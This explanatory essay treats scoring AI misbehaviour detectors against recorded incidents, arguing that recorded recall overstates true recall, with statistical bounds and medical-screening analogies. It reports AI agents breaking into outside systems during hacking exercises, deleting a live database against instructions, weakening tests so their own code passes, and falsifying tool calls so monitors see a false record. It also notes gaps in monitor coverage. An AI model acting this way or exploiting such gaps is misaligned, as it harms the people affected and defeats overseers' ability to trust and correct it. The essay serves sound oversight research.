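# Testing AI detectors on past incidents: what recall against the record shows

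## What it means to score a detector on past incidents

A detector is any system that flags events its operators want to know about, such as a chatbot user extracting instructions for a weapon or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software) deleting files it had no permission to touch. Most such detectors are AI classifiers, or language models with a prompt that describes what to look for. A common way to show that a detector works is to run it on known incidents and report the share it catches.

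Suppose a company lets AI agents work on its own software. Over two years, its staff confirm 50 cases in which an agent did something harmful that nobody had authorised. The company then builds a new detector and runs it on the stored transcripts of those cases. The detector flags 48 of the 50, so the company reports 96% recall.

An incident is a real occurrence of the event, whether or not anyone noticed it. The incident record is the list of incidents that someone noticed, confirmed and wrote down, and this company's has 50 entries. The log is the stored traffic those entries came from, including everything harmless. The company's detector is a monitor because it reads the actions of another AI system. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes how large developers use separate models as monitors to review transcripts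 of what agents did. Human reviewers then judge whatever the monitors flag. Rescoring means running a detector on the stored transcript of an old incident. A replay goes further, because the evaluator reconstructs the situation and runs the AI system in it again.

### What the company can count

Most detectors give each case a score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Every transcript in the log then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was flagged and whether it contains an incident.

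| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Caught: 48 in the record, plus an unknown number outside it | Missed: 2 in the record, plus an unknown number outside it |
| Harmless | False alarm: unknown | Correctly passed: unknown |

Three rates come out of these cells:

- Recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed)
- Precision = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms)
- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed)

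The company knows only part of the top row. Its 96% is recorded recall, the share of incidents in the record that the monitor flags. True recall is the share of all incidents, recorded or not, that the monitor flags. It can be much lower, depending on how many incidents reached the record and how many of the rest the monitor flags. OpenAI has published a similar figure, reporting that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases".

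The bottom row is empty because the company never ran the monitor on harmless transcripts. Running it on them would give the total number of flags, but someone would still have to read the flagged transcripts to tell false alarms from unrecorded incidents. Without that row, even a useless monitor could have 96% recall, since a threshold low enough to flag everything gives 100%.

Suppose the log holds a million transcripts and the 50 incidents are the only ones in it. The monitor catches 48 of them, so its reported recall is 96% regardless of its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the monitor also raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 200 is real. If the rate is 0.01%, it raises about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in three is real.

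In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test of several detectors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. The classifiers that stop users of its Fable 5 model from carrying out cyberattacks had perfect recall, meaning they would have blocked all three incidents, but they could hardly distinguish an incident from the legitimate exercise around it. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of words) of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them before the model had reached the public internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in hacking exercises because they flag too much.

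A detector's score also depends on what counts as catching an incident. In the same test, a second classifier, which vets the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and 7% in the last. Anthropic counted this as two out of three, because blocking 7% of the actions might not have prevented the harm. If a single denied action counted as a catch, the score would be three out of three.

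### Four claims the 96% might support

People use a score like 96% to back at least four different claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

At a minimum, a score on past incidents can show whether the detector still catches what it used to catch. Engineers call this kind of check a regression test. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, a regression test should have a pass rate near 100%, because a drop means that something has broken. The guide recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. To keep such a suite current, an Anthropic course page requires the team that owned a production incident to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite permanently. Both documents concern tests of agents, but the same reasoning applies to detectors.

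For a regression test, our company needs the previous version's result on each of the same 50 incidents. A new version that catches 96% has regressed if the old one caught all 50, but not if both missed the same two. Whether the cases are new to the detector matters much less here, because a regression suite deliberately uses familiar cases. The guide adds that a suite should include cases where the behaviour ought not to occur. On a suite made up only of incidents, a monitor can improve its score just by flagging more.

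To show that the monitor beats another detector, the company has to run both on all 50 incidents, with thresholds that give them equal false positive rates; otherwise the one with the looser threshold has an unfair advantage. Suppose the rival catches 45, three fewer than the monitor. Only the cases on which the detectors disagree help to rank them. If the monitor catches four that the rival missed, and misses one that the rival caught, the comparison depends on just five cases. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that favourable to the monitor 6 times in 32, or nearly one time in five. A rival that found many of the incidents in the first place also has an advantage, because it will score well on them.

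Saying that the monitor will catch 96% of future incidents is a forecast, which is a much bolder claim than saying it caught 48 of 50 past ones. Even if those 50 were a random draw from the same population as future incidents, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%. A record is seldom a random draw, because people keep cases in which something went wrong, and there is some evidence of how badly such collections can predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. One method used prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. The other took a representative sample of real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose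 frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the past prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the representative sample did so 92% of the time.

That study measured how often models misbehave, so it applies to detectors only by analogy. Representative data also did not guarantee a good forecast. The method predicted that one form of cheating on tasks, "calculator hacking", would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live product.

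Live conditions can also differ from the test in how much of the transcript is available. Our company scored finished transcripts, whereas a monitor that has to stop an agent midway sees only what has happened so far. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared these two situations for monitors that judge another model's reasoning. Their miss rate was 38.3% when they saw the complete reasoning and 42.2% when they read it step by step, without the conclusion. The gap is modest, and the paper warns against treating it as a calibrated estimate of how much the miss rate rises in live use. It also notes that a live monitor repeatedly judges the same unfinished transcript, and each judgment is another chance to interrupt harmless work.

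Even an accurate forecast of recall would not establish the boldest claim, that few incidents are going unnoticed now, because a monitor catches nothing in traffic it never reads. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an attack by internal OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors did not identify the attack because they did not run on the evaluations involved. The agents had also learned to falsify their tool calls, so a monitor that did read the transcripts would have seen a false account of what the agents had done. The outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out traffic from outside the company's coding tool and missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent launches. Developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor.

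A record with few incidents is also weak evidence that little goes unnoticed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a system may have no recorded harm because of limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. Deliberate searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, came to light in August in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. A company that claims little goes unnoticed therefore has to know how much of its traffic the monitor reads and estimate how many incidents neither the monitor nor anyone else has found.

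### Why evaluators use past incidents

Serious incidents are so rare that a test without them would mostly be a test on harmless traffic. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so a random sample of a million transcripts from that pool would have had about a one-in-seventy chance of containing any of those runs.

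The alternative is to use planted cases, which are artificial incidents that an evaluator puts into the data to see whether the detector flags them. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors this way and call the planted cases synthetic attacks. GovAI notes that the resulting catch rates are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones, and that resemblance is hard to achieve. When Anthropic rebuilt its hacking incidents in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, but in all of those runs the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake. According to Williams and colleagues, artificial tests of AI models have this weakness in general, because models sometimes recognise them as tests. Such tests also tend to cover too few situations and to over-represent the ones a designer thought of as difficult.

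A past incident is realistic because it happened, and it may be something no test designer would have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations, and it reports that better results on those evaluations went along with safer behaviour in actual use. It also tested a new monitoring system on replays of a small set of the old situations. OpenAI says the system caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but it doesn't give a catch rate or a false positive rate.

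### Three doubts and an order of work

When a detector scores high on past incidents, the first thing to suspect is leakage, meaning that information about the incidents may have reached the detector beforehand through its training data, its prompt or the choice of threshold. The score may also be high because people record the incidents they notice, which are likely to be the easier ones to detect. Nobody can compute true recall from the record alone, because nobody knows how many incidents are missing from it.

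An evaluator should first write down which claim the score is meant to support, since a regression test can skip much of the remaining work. The next step is to find out how each incident was discovered, such as through a staff report, an earlier detector, visible damage or a random audit, because a record built mainly by one route needs different handling from a mixed one. The evaluator should check for leakage before running the detector, so that nobody decides which incidents to exclude after seeing which ones it missed. Then the evaluator fixes the detector's version and threshold, and runs it on the original inputs and on a sample of ordinary traffic, which begins to fill the bottom row of the table. Estimating the unrecorded incidents comes last and usually takes the most work, because people have to go through material that nobody had any reason to suspect. A company that lacks the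 resources for that step can still publish its recorded recall next to a false positive rate, as long as it makes no claim about how much is going unnoticed.

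## What a high score says about incidents nobody recorded

A company whose monitor flags 48 of 50 recorded incidents has not tested it on unrecorded ones. The monitor may flag fewer than 96% of those, because whatever makes an incident easy for staff to notice also tends to make it easy for a monitor to flag.

### An example with obvious and subtle incidents

Suppose 100 incidents happened over a year. Half were obvious, such as an agent wiping a database that people used every day. The other half were subtle, such as an agent weakening a test so that its own code would pass. Staff recorded 60% of the obvious incidents and 2% of the subtle ones, while the monitor flagged 95% of the obvious incidents and 20% of the subtle ones. Within each group, staff were no more likely to record an incident the monitor flagged than one it missed.

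| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents that staff record | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Recorded incidents that the monitor flags | 28.5 | 0.2 | 28.7 |
| All incidents that the monitor flags | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5 |

The fractional counts are averages over many such years. Recorded recall is 28.7 ÷ 31, or about 93%, but true recall is 57.5%. Among the 69 incidents that nobody recorded, the monitor flags only 28.8, or 42%. The company couldn't discover this problem from the record, because 30 of the 31 recorded incidents are obvious ones, which the monitor is good at flagging.

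A team that used the recorded score to decide what to work on next would also choose the wrong improvement. Catching 99% of obvious incidents instead of 95% would raise recorded recall from 93% to 96%, but true recall would only reach 59.5%. Catching 60% of subtle incidents instead of 20% would raise true recall to 77.5%, but recorded recall would only reach 94%.

### The identity behind the gap

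A little algebra gives the size of the gap between recorded recall and true recall. For each incident, let d be 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if it was recorded and 0 if not. E[·] is the average over all incidents, recorded or not. Then E[d] is true recall, E[r] is record coverage, and E[dr] is the share of all incidents that are both recorded and flagged. Recorded recall is therefore E[dr] ÷ E[r].

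The covariance of d and r measures whether the two tend to go together. By definition, Cov(d, r) = E[dr] − E[d] × E[r]. Solving for E[dr] and dividing by E[r] gives:

recorded recall = true recall + Cov(d, r) ÷ E[r]

In the example, E[dr] is 0.287 and E[d] × E[r] is 0.575 × 0.31, or 0.178, so the covariance is 0.109. Dividing the covariance by the coverage of 0.31 gives 0.351, which means recorded recall exceeds true recall by 35 percentage points. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, derive the same identity for any large dataset that is not a random sample.

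The two recalls are equal only when the covariance is zero, which means that the monitor flags recorded and unrecorded incidents at the same rate. People who train classifiers on incomplete labels often make the stronger assumption that the labelled cases are a random subset of all the real ones. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) argue in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that this assumption often fails, for instance because people label the cases that are "more obviously positive". They point out that a medical record contains a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends partly on how bad the symptoms were.

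Making the record bigger doesn't help if it grows in the same way. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reviews a version of the identity by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who splits the error into three factors:

error = correlation between d and r × √((1 − coverage) ÷ coverage) × standard deviation of d

For the example this is 0.476 × 1.49 × 0.494, which again comes to 0.351. The number of incidents does not appear in the formula. Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be about equally accurate. Here the effective sample size of the 31 recorded incidents is about two. If there were a thousand times as many incidents and staff recorded them at the same rates, the record would have 31,000 entries and its effective sample size would still be about two. Nobody can estimate the correlation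 from the record alone, because every incident in it has r = 1.

If the company knew how likely staff were to record each kind of incident, it could correct the score. Bekker and colleagues weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of getting a label. In the example, a recorded obvious incident would count as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, incidents, and a recorded subtle one as 50. The weighted recall is then right on average, at 57.5%. But the subtle half of the estimate typically depends on a single incident. If the monitor flags that incident, the estimate is about 97.5%, and if it doesn't, about 47.5%. In more than a third of such years, staff would record no subtle incidents, so there would be none to reweight.

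### When the score is too low

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose an older detector catches 80 of 100 incidents, and software closes those 80 without adding them to the record. Ten of the 20 it misses cause damage that somebody notices and writes down. A new monitor flags 95% of the incidents the older detector caught and 40% of those it missed. The new monitor's true recall is 84%, because it flags 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, but its recorded recall is 40%, because the record contains only incidents the older detector missed.

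On that record the older detector would score zero, however good it was. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the same point about test sets that researchers build from a language system's mistakes. Any system that makes mistakes will score zero on a set made up of them, so the paper calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

Breast screening provides real data on both kinds of record, because many cancers that radiologists don't find at screening come to light later. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial AI system on about a million old examinations from Norway's national programme. With a threshold that flagged the most suspicious 10% of examinations, the results were:

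| Cancers in the test | Number | Share the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 5,977 | 92.8% |
| Surfaced within two years of screening | 1,812 | 38.2% |
| Both groups together | 7,789 | 80.1% |

Compared with its recall on all known cancers, a hospital would overstate the AI's recall by 13 points if it tested only on cancers its radiologists had found, and understate it by 42 points if it tested only on cancers that surfaced later. The gap isn't limited to this AI system and these machines. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which covered nearly 100,000 examinations, the AI gave the highest risk score to 89.7% of the cancers found at screening and 44.6% of those that surfaced later.

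Even the 80.1% isn't quite true recall. It leaves out cancers that had not surfaced within the two years, and it includes some that no reader could have seen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women whose cancers had surfaced after a clear screening. They judged that the images of 19 of these women had shown no sign of cancer. An AI agent's misconduct may likewise leave no trace in the transcript that a monitor reads. A company should decide before the test whether such incidents count as misses. They should count if the company wants to make a claim about how much harm goes unnoticed, even though no change to the monitor's prompt or threshold would catch them.

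### Bounds that need no assumption about the missing incidents

A company that knows its record coverage can put limits on true recall without assuming anything about the unrecorded incidents. (It could measure coverage with a random audit, or estimate it from the overlap between independent searches, a method called capture-recapture.) Let c be record coverage, q recorded recall and u the monitor's recall on unrecorded incidents. Then:

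true recall = c × q + (1 − c) × u

Everything on the right is known except u, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives:

c × q ≤ true recall ≤ c × q + 1 − c

With 31% coverage and 92.6% recorded recall, true recall lies between about 29% and 98%. The actual figure is 57.5%, but the range is wide enough to include both very good and very poor monitors. In the Norwegian data, cancers found at screening made up 76.7% of known cancers, and the AI scored 92.8% on those cancers. From these two figures alone, one could work out that the AI flagged between 71% and 94% of all known cancers.

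This approach is called partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. The economist Charles Manski has developed it since 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which here is 1 − c. Election polls are an extreme case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

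For the company with 96% recorded recall, the limits depend on coverage as follows:

| Record coverage | Lowest possible true recall | Highest possible true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 96% |
| 80% | 77% | 97% |
| 50% | 48% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | nearly 100% |

When the score is high, true recall can be much further below it than above it. The lower limit on true recall can never exceed the record's coverage, so a company that wants to guarantee a true recall of 80% needs a record that covers at least 83% of incidents. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend bounds of this kind for research on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, because they say these collections favour highly visible events.

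A longer record does not narrow the range unless coverage rises too. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, notes that identification problems lessen only with a different and better type of data, such as one with fewer missing values.

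Manski argues that researchers should accept wide ranges like these, even though they would like stronger conclusions. He recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. A company that presents its recorded recall as its true recall is making the very strong assumption that the monitor catches the same share of unrecorded incidents as of recorded ones.

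Dominitz and Manski favour a middle option, which is to limit how far the missing cases may differ from the observed ones. Suppose the company in the example assumes that recall on unrecorded incidents is no higher than on recorded ones and at most 30 points lower. True recall would then lie between 72% and 93%. This range is much narrower than 29% to 98%, but it excludes the true recall of 57.5% because the real gap is 51 points. Allowing for a gap of 55 points, roughly the one in the Norwegian screening data, gives a range of 55% to 93%, which contains the true figure. A gap from breast screening is hardly evidence about AI agents, but it does show that 30 points would not have been a cautious guess.

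### Small records and repeated incidents

Recall measured on a few dozen recorded incidents is itself uncertain. Suppose a monitor flags all 20 incidents in a record. A monitor that catches 86% of such incidents would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, because 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the monitor's recall is therefore 86%. Raising that limit to 95% would require catching 59 incidents out of 59.

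The 86% recall applies only to the kinds of incidents that get recorded. If the record covers 31% of all incidents, we can only be sure that true recall is at least 0.31 × 0.86, or 27%.

These limits also hold only if every incident is a separate test of the monitor. Incidents often come in campaigns, or groups with a shared cause. One attacker may send the same jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) with small changes, or one badly configured task may lead an agent to misbehave in the same way ten times. A monitor that catches one incident in a campaign will probably catch them all. If 50 recorded incidents come from five campaigns of ten, a perfect score is closer to five successes than to fifty. Fifty out of fifty would give a lower limit of 94%, while five out of five gives 55%.

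The more alike a campaign's incidents are, the less each one adds to the test. A standard approximation for the effective number of incidents is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of records, m is the number per campaign, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two incidents from the same campaign. With 50 records in campaigns of ten, the effective number is about nine if ρ is 0.5 and five or six if ρ is 0.9. Similarly, Anthropic's four break-ins comprised seven runs, so a detector that flagged all seven would not have passed seven independent tests.

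Hovda and colleagues faced a version of this problem because many women had attended screening several times. They used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random (here, all of one woman's examinations) and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results reflects the number of women instead of the number of examinations. The method works well with thousands of groups but poorly with five. If a monitor caught everything in all five campaigns, every draw would give 100%, and the uncertainty would appear to be zero. With so few campaigns, reporting the result for each one is more informative.

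### Why failing counts for more than passing

A test result is evidence for one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing one probability by the other. Suppose an evaluator has either a good monitor, which catches 95% of obvious incidents and 80% of subtle ones, or a poor monitor, which catches 95% of obvious incidents and 20% of subtle ones. Both monitors have a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 obvious incidents, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a perfect score doesn't help the evaluator tell which monitor it is. Testing on 200 obvious incidents wouldn't help either, but testing on a single subtle one would, because the good monitor is four times as likely to flag it.

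In practice, a poor monitor is usually a little worse on obvious incidents too, so the test has some value, mostly when a monitor fails it. Suppose a good monitor catches 96% of the kind of incident in the record, a poor one catches 92%, and a monitor must catch at least 18 of 20 incidents to pass. The good monitor passes 96% of the time and the poor one 79%.

| Result | Probability with the good monitor | Probability with the poor monitor | Likelihood ratio |
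|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 96% | 79% | 1.2 in favour of good |
| Fail | 4% | 21% | 4.8 in favour of poor |

An evaluator who started out 50% confident that the monitor was good would be 55% confident after it passed the test and 17% confident after it failed.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test is easy. The poor monitor passes 79% of the time, so even if the good monitor always passed, a pass could multiply the odds that a monitor is good by at most 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3. The evidence from a failure has no such limit, and it gets stronger the more reliably good monitors pass. Before rejecting a monitor, though, the evaluator should check the incidents it missed, because an entry may be mislabelled or its transcript cut short.

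When the recorded incidents are hard to detect, a pass is more informative than a failure. Suppose the record consists of incidents that an older detector missed, and a monitor must catch at least half of them to pass. If a good monitor passes 60% of the time and a poor one 5%, a pass is 12 times as likely from a good monitor as from a poor one, while a failure is only 2.4 times as likely from a poor monitor as from a good one. Records built from incidents that staff noticed are more often easy, so a failure on known incidents is usually more informative than a pass.

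### Comparing two detectors on the same record

If a record flatters two detectors equally, the error cancels when the company compares them. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the two detectors' flags and subtracting one identity from the other gives:

difference in recorded recall = difference in true recall + Cov(d₁ − d₂, r) ÷ E[r]

The ranking of two detectors can therefore be right even when both scores are far too high. Sampling error aside, it is right when one detector catches more of every kind of incident. Both are tested on the same mix of obvious and subtle cases, so a detector that is better at each kind will score higher whatever the mix.

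The danger lies in detectors with different strengths. Suppose that a rival to the monitor catches fewer obvious incidents but many more subtle ones:

| | Obvious incidents caught | Subtle incidents caught | Recorded recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 95% | 20% | 93% | 57.5% |
| Rival | 85% | 60% | 84% | 72.5% |

The monitor leads by 8 points on recorded incidents but is 15 points worse across all incidents. If we assume nothing about the unrecorded incidents, an 8-point lead guarantees the right ranking only if the record covers more than about 92% of all incidents.

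Evaluators can compare two detectors' true recall without knowing how many incidents both missed. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) do this for search systems, whose recall is the share of all relevant documents they find. They pool everything that any system retrieved for a query and have a language model judge each document. The total number of relevant documents may be unknown, but it is the same for every system, so finding more of them later rescales all the recall scores for that query by the same factor.

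For incidents, the company would run both detectors over the same traffic and have people check everything that either one flags. If one finds 40 real incidents and the other 30, the first has a third more true recall on that traffic, however many incidents neither flagged. The comparison is fair only if the two have equal false positive rates. It is also less reliable if the company averages recall over several categories of incident, since newly found incidents may lower measured recall in one category more than in another. In tests on four datasets, Nelson and colleagues found that only systems with nearly identical average scores swapped ranks as the pool grew.

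If nobody checks what a new detector flags outside the record, its extra finds add nothing to its score. Nelson and colleagues simulated this by removing the relevant documents that only one family of search systems had found. They did this for six families on four datasets, each with 11 systems and so 55 pairs to rank. The removals reversed 10 pairwise rankings on one dataset, 8 on another, 1 on a third and none on the last, where the families' results overlapped more.

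A thorough enough record can still rank kinds of detectors that did not exist when it was compiled. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested a collection from 1999. Its builders had pooled the top 100 results per query from 71 entries in a search-engine evaluation, including some that relied on people searching by hand, and assessors had judged 86,830 documents. Voorhees and colleagues ran five newer entries, three of them based on neural networks, and had assessors judge another 3,842 documents retrieved by these and by some older entries left out of the original pool. Only 158 were relevant. Adding them left the ranking of all 134 entries almost unchanged, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The collection's builders had searched deeply and in many different ways, and few companies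 have done the same for their incident records.

A record built from one detector's misses distorts rankings in the opposite direction, against that detector. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 language models on questions selected because they were hard for one model. The selection disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same base model, and the ranking changed depending on which model was used to select the questions. A company whose record consists of its current monitor's misses can't use that record to decide whether to replace the monitor. Any replacement that caught a single incident would score higher, even if it missed most of what the current monitor catches.

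## Finding out how incidents got into the record

What a high score shows depends on how people discovered the recorded incidents. Two companies may each have a record of 50 incidents, one built from staff complaints and the other from reading transcripts at random. Catching 48 of the 50 is much stronger evidence of a monitor's ability at the second company, because incidents there didn't have to attract anyone's attention to be recorded. An evaluator therefore needs to know each incident's discovery route, meaning how people found it.

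### Six filters between an incident and the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the path into a public incident database to a funnel. An incident has to pass six filters in turn to be included.

One incident that passed all six happened in July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, compiled from 17 kinds of source.

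| Filter | Why the Replit deletion passed | What drops out here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A live database was gone | An agent quietly weakens a test, and the software still runs |
| Attribution | The agent had issued the commands itself | An engineer blames a lost file on a faulty disk |
| Recording | Someone wrote down what had happened | A user restores a backup and carries on |
| Disclosure | An account of it became public | A company settles the matter privately with its customer |
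| Capture | The registry's compilers came across that account | The only account is a forum post in a language they don't search |
| Scope | An agent had acted through its tools, which is what the registry covers | A chatbot gives harmful advice without using any tools |

A small disadvantage at each filter becomes a large one overall, because the pass rates multiply. Suppose each filter lets through 80% of the obvious incidents that reach it and 50% of the subtle ones. After six filters, 26% of the obvious incidents are left and only 1.6% of the subtle ones.

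According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone names the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly notes that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone could report.

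The same filters apply to a company's internal record. Disclosure here means that an engineer tells the safety team, and scope means that the team agrees the event was an incident. Engineers may keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites interviews with pilots in Greece who held back reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers.

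### What hospitals found when they checked

Hospitals have measured how many injuries caused by medical care go unreported. Reviewers read a random sample of patient files, list these injuries, and check which ones staff had reported.

In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 960 patient files from a 650-bed hospital in Linköping, Sweden, drawing 20 at random each month from 2009 to 2012. Two nurses searched each file for up to 20 minutes for clues to possible harm, then decided with a physician whether care had injured the patient. They found 271 such injuries, known as adverse events. About half had led to a hospital stay or prolonged one, and eight had contributed to a death. Staff had entered only 17 of them (6.3%) in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

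With only 17 matches, the true coverage could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 10% because of sampling error alone. The study included only one hospital and left out its children's, psychiatric and obstetric wards. Its reviewers matched events to reports by date and patient details, which some reports lacked, so they may have missed a few matches. They also didn't count events that staff had reported but that didn't appear in the files.

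The reviewers probably missed some events too. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, had two teams review the same 350 orthopaedic admissions with different methods. Together the teams found 160 adverse events, but the team using the Linköping method found only 99 (62%) before seeing the other team's results. If the Linköping reviewers missed events at the same rate, and staff had reported none of the missed events, true coverage would be about 4%. If staff had reported the missed events as often as the others, coverage would still be 6.3%.

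Voluntary reporting typically identifies only a small share of harmful events. Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, cite evaluations in which it identified 2% to 8% of them.

The Linköping record received 24,834 reports over the four years, including near misses. But if the sample is representative, staff reported only about 2,300 of the roughly 36,000 adverse events in the hospital's 128,100 admissions.

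If a vendor tests a detector on the 17 reported events and the detector flags them all, its recall on all 271 could still be anywhere from 6.3% to 100%, by the bounds in the previous section, because the test doesn't measure how many of the other 254 it would flag.

Coverage is higher when hospitals use more than staff reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about harm events that an earlier review had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) in a reporting or surveillance system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had missed 49%, and the remaining 16% were unclear. Most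 of the captured events came from reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%), neither of which requires staff to volunteer a report.

In 46% of the missed events, staff had seen what happened but had not regarded it as harm. TechTarget reports that in another 20%, staff could not tell the event from the patient's underlying disease. An engineer who watches an agent work around a permission check may similarly take it for normal behaviour.

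The hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than those that caused temporary harm. According to the title of another report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation. A company therefore can't assume that its record contains its worst incidents.

### How much AI incident databases cover

No one has done a comparable check for AI incidents in general, mainly because nobody has a random sample of AI use to read. The closest check covers self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build largely from news articles.

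They compared monthly incident counts rather than matching individual crashes. For each source, they used the level and trend of the counts to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123). The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

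A kappa of 0.062 means that changes in the number of media-reported incidents are almost no guide to changes in the number of actual collisions. It does not mean that the database covers 6.2% of crashes. Part of the disagreement may come from scope, since the database's list included crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues do not consider autonomous. The paper also gives the overlap between the sources as 85 months, although its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

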